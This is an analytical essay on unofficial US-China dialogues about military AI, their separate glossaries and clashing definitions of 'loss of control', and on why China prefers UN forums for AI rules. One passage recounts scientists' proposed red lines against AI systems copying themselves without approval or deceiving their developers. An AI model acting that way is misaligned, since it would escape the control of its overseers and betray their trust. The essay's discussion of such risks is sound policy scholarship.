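Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traces the dialogue to a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019, where Brookings proposed it to the center's chair, a former vice foreign minister. The first round followed in October. The teams have usually met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, according to Xiao and other participants in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public panel. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) reports that more than forty members attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026.

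Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. The Chinese side is based at a university center but has close military ties. The fourteen people who worked on its first glossary include two retired senior colonels and two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 apparently included nobody from either country's defense ministry, so in this respect the unofficial group was closer to the people who build and use military AI.

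The teams published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thinks the most useful early exercise was a set of memos in which each side wrote down how it thought AI systems fail. The memos made it harder to believe that the other side was ignoring these failures, a belief that gives an army a reason to cut corners too so that it doesn't fall behind.

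The teams also worked through invented crises, such as the accidental use of a conventional weapon guided by AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, left out which country had made the mistake, so that neither team had to defend itself. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two teams took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

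### Two glossaries

Participants soon found that they used the same words to mean different things. Each team wrote its own glossary rather than try to agree on common definitions, so China Daily's description of a shared glossary is misleading. Xiao said the participants were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of work.

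The American glossary, from Brookings (2024), first appeared on 30 August 2024. It covers weapons, unmanned vehicles, machine learning, command, and the relationship between people and machines. It gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, mostly about risk and escalation. Some of the new definitions are precise. A "catastrophic" risk, for example, is one that could permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

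The American team took many definitions from Pentagon documents. The Chinese team drew on military dictionaries, national standards and China's 2022 paper for the CCW. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) repeats that paper's five features of an unacceptable weapon. Chinese experts therefore used a position written for a UN-linked body in a bilateral exchange with Americans.

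The American and Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" quite differently. Under the American definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. The Chinese experts describe the phrase as a scholars' concept, "not an official military term", and define it as human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike. An officer who studied a valley, found only enemy armour there and launched a well-tested loitering munition could satisfy the American definition, but under the Chinese one somebody would also have to approve the munition's dive onto its target. The Chinese definition is stricter, although it does not bind the Chinese armed forces.

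### "Loss of control" in a crisis

The most important difference may be over "loss of control", the danger both governments most often say they want to prevent. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | Humans are unable to direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate as humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
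| A system that does the wrong thing but still obeys a recall order | Not included | Included |
| A model that teaches terrorists to make chemical weapons | Not mentioned | Included |

Suppose the two governments promise to call each other at once if either loses control of a military AI system. An American surveillance drone then mistakes a Chinese coast guard ship for the vessel it was sent to follow, and flies straight at the ship. After six minutes the operator notices and orders the drone home, and it obeys. Nobody calls Beijing, because the operator could direct the drone throughout and so never lost control of it by the American definition. But the drone was not doing what its operators intended, which counts as a loss of control by the Chinese definition. Chinese officers who had tracked the drone and heard nothing might conclude that the approach was deliberate, or that the United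 States had broken its promise.

The reverse case could be worse. A Chinese officer might call to report a "loss of control" over a drone with the same fault, meaning that it has gone to the wrong place. The American who answers might take the phrase to mean that nobody can stop the drone, and recommend shooting it down.

The third row of the table would cause more trouble in a negotiation. American diplomats could sign a pledge to prevent "loss of control", taking the phrase to mean systems that escape human direction, and later face Chinese questions about what American chatbots tell extremists.

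Neither definition is official. Li says Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of the term, and built the entry partly from a Chinese government framework on AI safety. But diplomats who had read both glossaries would know not to rely on the term. Instead, they could list the events that require a call, such as when a system has left its assigned task or stopped responding to commands.

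### What the experts agreed and what they proposed

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams had agreed by the spring of 2024 that weapons that use AI should comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction and proportionality, and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These shared principles are the first step of safety exchange, and governments had already stated most of them separately.

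Members of both teams have since written about more practical measures, though as individual proposals. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers a method for deciding which military AI failures to address first, and Kahl responds with a list of measures. The two countries could:

- classify incidents and types of failure in the same way;
- notify each other of exercises that involve drone swarms, and afterwards share the safety lessons;
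- require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime;
- exchange principles for testing and evaluation, and the processes for documenting them, "(not code)".

The last of these would belong to the third step, and the words in brackets show its limit. Kahl explains that a drone with AI looks much like one without it, so proving what the software does requires openness that may expose weaknesses or help spies. Test results for real weapons would be at least as sensitive as code. The Chinese glossary limits transparency in a similar way, defining it as something that "shall not be harmful to national interests".

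Chinese participants disagree about how far cooperation with the United States should go. Their essays appear in the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi Haotian of Peking University describes "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices" as a future possibility. Sun Chenghao of CISS would rather build on principles the governments already share than rush into military dialogues or technical cooperation.

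Qi is more specific about incidents, and says a crisis channel should establish whether an apparent malfunction is real, whether it is spreading and whether somebody has faked it, rather than try to settle blame or end the crisis. Each side would send a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what it had done to contain the problem. This is considerably more detail than either government has published about the channel announced in September 2026.

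Participants in the dialogue have completed the first step among experts and rehearsed the second in their games. The early memos on failure come closest to the third step because they dealt with how systems go wrong. But participants describe the memos as general understandings, not as test methods or results, and no inspections have taken place.

### Scientists and other unofficial meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists from China, the United States and other countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They first met in Britain in October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction or deceiving its own developers. They called for research on ways to verify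 safety claims when they met in Venice that September, and they met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

These scientists are better placed than most diplomats to compare testing methods, but they discuss the most advanced models in general rather than military systems. Their statements would help with military AI mainly where armed forces adapt such models. The American and Chinese governments have not adopted the red lines in any joint text.

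Other groups also touch on military AI. In December 2025, a dialogue in Beijing organised by the Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate discussed crisis prevention and AI's effect on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported it. Two months earlier, participants in a dialogue on the digital economy wrote joint recommendations on AI, semiconductors and mobile networks, which appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Joint texts seem easier to produce on commercial questions than on weapons.

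Some of these meetings are "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and private experts both take part. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and American participants from the Asia Society and elsewhere met in Beijing in August 2026.

### Whether any of this reaches governments

The organisers' best evidence is the Lima statement. Brookings published the two teams' agreement on nuclear decisions in April 2024, and Xi and Biden endorsed the same principle in Lima that November. Kahl said the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary for the statement. That is hard to believe, since the glossary appeared less than three months before Lima and the official negotiation had taken about a year.

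In 2022, the United States had promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear decisions, so the dialogue did not need to persuade Washington. Any effect it had was probably in Beijing. CISS does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry, which gives CISS scholars a way to pass on what they hear. They could have told officials that the Americans were serious and that the principle carried no hidden demand. This is plausible, but no Chinese official has said on the record that it happened.

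A speaker quoted in a DefenseScoop (2024) report on a Track 2 meeting in Thailand apparently credited unofficial talks for AI's inclusion in the results of the 2023 summit, doubting that it would have been included otherwise. Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. Qi also asks both governments to remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep the dialogues' findings out of military decisions. Most people who say these talks have influence organise, attend or fund them.

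Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former official, acknowledges having heard scepticism about Track 2 both inside and outside government, and raises it with David Edelman, another American participant, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman replies that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, and that experts can try out ideas which governments remain free to disown. This reply explains why a government might find the talks useful, but does not show that any government has used them. In a 2024 article listed by China-US Focus, Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues more confidently that talks led by non-governmental organisations will do more for security than official ones, because the two governments want such different things from AI.

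In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting, with three rounds of talks between February 2025 and February 2026 alone. But Xiao said at the 2025 panel that new sanctions made meetings harder and that tension between the countries had limited progress.

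Chinese participants also depend on official tolerance. Professors at a military university could hardly discuss AI weapons with a former Pentagon official if their superiors objected. They are therefore less free to criticise Chinese policy, and Schneider noted that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish military AI policies like those of the United States. But their attendance also suggests that Beijing does not consider military AI a subject for the UN alone, since it could easily have stopped these meetings and has allowed them for seven years.

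### The United Nations in the unofficial talks

Participants on both sides expect bilateral work to contribute to wider rules. Meserole said the founders were thinking of nuclear non-proliferation, where they believed useful norms first emerged between two powers and then spread. In June 2026, Edelman and Xiao presented the dialogue together at a UN conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics, but neither glossary is known to have shaped a UN text.

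The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which hosted that conference, does not seem to regard such talks as competition. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that the institute's director, Robin Geiss, told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare.

Sun's essay in the Tsinghua collection connects the two levels most explicitly. Sun proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept the Lima principle, and then take it to the UN with a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons and responsible use of military AI. Track 2 experts would meanwhile work out which other strategic weapons the principle might cover. Sun adds that the plan is not meant to create a "G2", a world run by two powers. The proposal is very close to what the channelling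 reading predicts, but it comes from a scholar, and only weeks before the collection appeared, the Chinese government had not mentioned the Lima sentence at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

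## Competing explanations of the preference

Sun Chenghao's plan to take the Lima principle to the UN assumes that China wants more from the UN than delay. Observers disagree about whether it does. Their five main explanations of China's preference lead to different expectations about how China will behave when a text's forum, author or strictness changes.

### The UN as the only universal body

China says it prefers the UN because the UN is the only body that includes every country, and so the only one that can make legitimate rules for all of them. Wang Yi stated this most strictly in September 2024, when he told a meeting on AI capacity-building that the world had "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core.

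Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied how Chinese diplomats argue for UN forums by coding 794 documents containing Chinese speeches at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They counted how often passages about AI also dealt with another theme. Development accounted for 40% of these overlaps, governance for 29%, security for 13%, and criticism of the West or of hegemony for less than 2%. They conclude that China presents the UN as the only legitimate place to make rules and deliberately keeps its principles vague.

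The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because counting themes cannot reveal a motive. They also show that China argues for the UN mostly on development grounds. Even the passages on security increasingly concern cybersecurity and data protection, so they contain little about weapons.

China may be sincere about legitimacy, since many other governments hold the same view. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), many of the countries behind the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance value it for its legitimacy. But if universal membership were China's main concern, it should prefer the General Assembly to the smaller Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

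### A veto, and freedom to build weapons

Western analysts more often say that China prefers slow forums where it can block a text. In the Lieber Institute article, Mako argues that this veto waters down ambitious proposals, while China's narrow definition of a prohibited weapon helps keep states divided. Mako expects no real change in China's position without outside pressure, and sees no such pressure coming.

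Kania (2018) offered this interpretation in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which applied the phrase "strategic ambiguity" to China four days after its delegation proposed a ban to the expert group. Hiebert makes a similar argument with newer evidence in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese armed forces had issued since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that could pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

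The procurement requests show that China wants these weapons, but not that it chose the UN to protect them. The United States is building similar weapons and rejects a UN role in governing AI, so countries with the same military ambition can take opposite views of the UN.

It therefore helps to separate the desire for a veto from the desire for military freedom. We would expect a government that wants a veto to care about procedure and be wary of any forum where others can outvote it. If it wants military freedom, it should care more about what a text says than where or how it is adopted. It would then accept a vague text even by majority vote, and resist a specific one even in the UN.

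### Support among developing countries

China may also use the UN to lead developing countries, which hold most of the votes there. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that China aligned closely with developing countries in UN discussions of AI and called for every nation to be included. The June 2026 white paper made the same appeal, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*.

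This explains China's offers of training and technology, but it works less well for weapons. The Tsinghua report *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi, 2023) examines what developing countries want from the CCW, drawing on 21 interviews with members of national delegations and observation of six expert group meetings. It found two opposed coalitions. Rich countries led by the United States wanted voluntary good practices, while thirteen developing countries wanted a binding ban on developing, trading, deploying and using lethal autonomous weapons.

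The thirteen had several reasons, including that they could not match the rich countries' research and feared becoming testing grounds. The report mentions American, British and French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and a Russian general's statement that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria.

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su put China in neither coalition. They discuss its 2021 position paper alongside NATO and Pentagon documents to illustrate how major powers rely on soft ethical rules. So these scholars, two of whom are based in China, think that on weapons China behaves more like a military power than an advocate for developing countries.

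Abstaining may do China little diplomatic harm. A diplomat from a developing country told the researchers that governing autonomous weapons was not a priority for many states, and some sent a single delegate or an intern to the expert group. Governments that care more about data centres than about loitering munitions are unlikely to turn against China over an abstention.

### Rules written by a rival

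The last explanation, which Chinese writers themselves give, is that China will not let the United States write the rules. Zhu and Su accused Washington of using "responsible AI" to gain influence, and they based the accusation on a longer history. They found that the United States and its partners were at the center of three bodies that deal with AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Group of Twenty (G20) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, while China and Russia took part only in the G20's principles. The report also quotes a French minister who urged the White House to join the Global Partnership, arguing that the West needed common rules if it did not want to adopt the Chinese model.

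China's foreign ministry hinted at the same attitude in September 2024, after China had stayed out of the REAIM blueprint in Seoul. Fox News reports that spokesperson Mao Ning did not explain the decision and instead referred reporters to China's own text, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Qi Haotian indirectly supports this explanation in the Tsinghua collection of June 2026, writing that China's positions do not fundamentally conflict in spirit with the American principles of "responsible AI". If so, the content of the American declaration was not the main obstacle to China's joining it.

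But Zhu and Su also give a counterexample. The G20 drew its AI principles from an OECD recommendation that, in their view, broadly matched an American executive order. China accepted those principles as a G20 member, so it can accept American ideas that come through a body it belongs to.

### The explanations and the record

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what China did.

| Explanation | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit |
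|---|---|---|---|
| Only the UN is universal | China supports the General Assembly and avoids smaller bodies | Votes for the resolutions on military AI; support for the UN's scientific panel | Abstentions on autonomous weapons; preference for the CCW; the founding of WAICO |
| China wants a veto | China supports the CCW and is cautious in the Assembly | Papers calling the CCW the best forum; abstentions on autonomous weapons | Votes for the resolutions on military AI; two-thirds voting in WAICO |
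| China wants military freedom | China accepts vague texts and resists specific ones in any forum | The five-part definition; endorsement of the first REAIM text but not the later ones | Refusal of the American declaration, whose terms were loose |
| China wants support from developing countries | China votes with them | The resolutions on military AI and on peaceful uses of technology | Abstentions on autonomous weapons, when most of them voted yes |
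| China will not accept a rival's text | China refuses American texts and accepts others | Refusal of the American declaration; Chinese wording in the Lima readouts | Co-sponsorship of the American AI resolution of 2024; refusal of the South Korean and Spanish REAIM texts |

No explanation fits every case. China's wish for a veto explains why it supported the CCW and hesitated when the Assembly pressed for a treaty. But that wish alone does not explain why China voted for the resolutions on military AI, since it had no veto over those either. China could accept them without a veto because they could not restrict any weapon. They only asked governments for their views and arranged a meeting.

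China's desire for a veto and its desire for military freedom together explain most of its record. It wants a veto over texts that might limit its armed forces, but accepts voting on everything else, including in WAICO.

This explanation risks fitting every case, because a critic can call any text China accepts harmless and any text it refuses restrictive. It is harder to apply to the American declaration, whose loose terms would have constrained China little. American authorship better explains why China refused that text.

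The legitimacy explanation is the hardest to judge, because supporting the UN has seldom required China to give anything up. The clearest exception is autonomous weapons, where China's abstentions suggest that universality is not its first concern when its own weapons would be affected.

The forum still seems to have some influence on China's position apart from who wrote the text, since China co-sponsored the US-drafted UN resolution on AI in 2024. However, that resolution was easier to accept because it concerned only civilian AI.

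The fourth REAIM summit, which Just Security reports Kenya will host in Nairobi in April 2027, will be a better test of these explanations. If China endorses a text as specific as the last two, its wish for developing countries' support will look more important than it does now. If it endorses only a vague text, or again declines to endorse a demanding one, the case that it wants to preserve its military freedom will be stronger.

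### Whether China wants rules that bind only others

Some American critics go further and argue that China favours international agreements because it intends to break them. The fullest recent version is Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Their argument has four steps:

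1. In the United States, the rule of law makes companies and officials obey a treaty once the country has joined it.
2. In China, the Communist Party can make sure that nobody enforces the same treaty.
3. A treaty that looks equal on paper would therefore restrain only the United States.
4. China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader while it caught up.

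Dodge and Hochberg add that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. They describe WAICO as an attempt to write the rules under cover of multilateral language. They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the WAICO argument and that they edited it. They want the United States to reject AI arms control and use export controls to deny China advanced chips, software and cloud services.

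The two legal systems do differ. An American company that ignored a treaty obligation might face a lawsuit, a congressional hearing or a leak to the press, and a Chinese company would have less to fear from all of these. China's secrecy about its weapons would also make a violation harder to detect.

The evidence that China intends to cheat is much weaker. Dodge and Hochberg's examples of broken arms treaties are German and Soviet, not Chinese, and there is no treaty on AI weapons yet to break. China says in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' October 2025 statement that it "strictly fulfills" its obligations under the CCW and the Arms Trade Treaty, and in its November 2025 working paper for the CCW that it submits its compliance reports on time. These are a government's claims about itself, and punctual reports do not prove compliance, but the accusation still lacks a case to support it.

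China's conduct also doesn't fit the critique. A government that planned to bind its rival and then cheat should want strict, binding limits as soon as possible. China has instead asked for negotiations to wait, and the narrow ban it proposes would hardly slow either country.

The claim that China wants to slow the leader in military AI has better support, some of it from Chinese-language sources. China's papers say that no country should seek absolute military advantage through AI, which would constrain the leading country most. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025), an article on how American military AI affects strategic stability, recommends that China increase its influence in international bodies and thereby constrain American attempts to use AI for military advantage and hegemony. It also recommends that China improve its own AI weapons and overtake the United States.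 Ding and Jiang are university scholars in Shanghai and do not speak for the government, but they recommend both of the aims that American critics suspect China of having.

One reply to the critics is that UN rules are unlikely to bind the United States against its will. It voted against all three resolutions on military AI in December 2025, and no treaty can bind it unless it joins. CSIS found that the United States was the only country to push back against calls at the UN for cooperation on governing AI, and thinks that White House adviser Michael Kratsios also signalled doubts about voluntary agreements. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected the REAIM summits in the same way, so part of its objection is to the UN itself.

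This reply answers the fear that China could use the UN to constrain the United States, but it does not show that China would keep a promise. The American votes may also have made it less risky for China to support a UN process, since Beijing knows that Washington will resist it.

Each side also attributes much the same motives to the other. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter whose article Geopolitechs summarises, thinks the United States avoids international rules to protect its lead, keep its policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous and write standards only with its allies. Jin adds that both countries fear the other would break an agreement or benefit from it without contributing. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

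Chinese and American sceptics agree on the practical difficulty behind that fear, which is that AI is hard to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Ding and Jiang add that military AI can be hidden in ordinary computing centres, and that even an inspector allowed to examine a system might not understand its training or its parameters.

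In a bilateral safety exchange, cheating is most dangerous when the two governments have promised restraint. If the United States stopped developing a type of drone swarm and China secretly continued, the United States would be worse off than without the agreement. A crisis channel carries less risk because neither side gives up a weapon by using it. China could lie about an accident, but American officers could check its account against their own radar.

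### Direct talks in Chinese scholarship

Chinese scholars who write about military AI mostly treat talks with the United States as a supplement to UN rules. A clear early example is Zhu Rongsheng's *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), which Tsinghua's CISS published one day after China presented its position paper to the review conference of the UN-linked CCW. Zhu proposed that the two governments add military AI to their official dialogue and explain their policy documents to each other, including the Pentagon's ethical principles and the paper China had just submitted in Geneva.

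Zhu wanted direct talks mainly to help the two countries manage a crisis, rather than to set general rules. Zhu described a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which China and the United States had both deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. Events moved quickly, the two sides communicated too little, and they lost control of the crisis, which became a local war. A UN resolution would not have given either side information about what the other's drones were doing.

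Ding and Jiang divide the work more systematically. They want international bodies to agree on limits, such as human approval of all critical nuclear decisions and an end to launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. They then give a separate list for China and the United States. The two countries would:

- require several layers of human supervision over any decision to launch nuclear weapons;
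- promise strict testing and verification of the weapon systems concerned;
- improve their hotlines, report emergencies and give notice of sensitive operations;
- agree not to use immature technology, or to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems by feeding it deceptive data.

Ding and Jiang do not ask China to wait for an international agreement before it begins on this list. They also write that arms control agreements succeed more often when fewer parties take part, which fits awkwardly with China's preference for the UN. They are discussing the many companies that now build military AI, but the same reasoning applies to states, and it suggests that an agreement between two governments is more likely to succeed than one among 128.

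Qi is flexible about the forum as well. In the June 2026 essay, Qi suggests that China and the United States promote common rules through the UN, the five permanent members of the Security Council, those five plus a few others, or any other platform that works. Qi would also make military AI a core subject of bilateral security talks, on the same level as nuclear weapons.

The scholars do not take the stricter view that direct talks are a privilege of great powers that China ought to limit, though Wang Yi's statement about a single set of rules and China's dislike of "small circles" could support it. Xiao's reply to Sisson describes governing military AI as a "special responsibility" of China and the United States, which makes talks between them a duty rather than a privilege. Sun Chenghao argues that no global rules on technology can work without the two countries, and that they would set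 an example by cooperating first. Sun's assurance that this is not a "G2" shows some concern about how such talks look to other countries, but that concern would affect how China describes an agreement with Washington more than whether it makes one.

The last possibility is that China uses the talks as a bargaining tool, agreeing to them or withholding them to get something else. None of these scholars recommends this, but that is weak evidence against it, because Chinese academics are unlikely to describe their government's diplomacy that way in print. China's behaviour gives the idea some support. It suspended arms control talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it has repeatedly raised American chip controls alongside AI. Suspending a bilateral channel is also an easier way to punish Washington than leaving the CCW, because China would lose its veto there if it left. If China does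 bargain this way, a safety exchange will be fragile for reasons unrelated to the UN.

American advice depends largely on which explanation the adviser believes. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, so they see no use in any agreement. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends that the two leaders agree on measures to prevent accidents, without unrealistic limits on military innovation. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similarly modest technical exchange. If military freedom is China's main concern, China is most likely to accept these limited proposals, because they would leave both countries free to build what they like. But they would not address China's demand that no country seek absolute military advantage.
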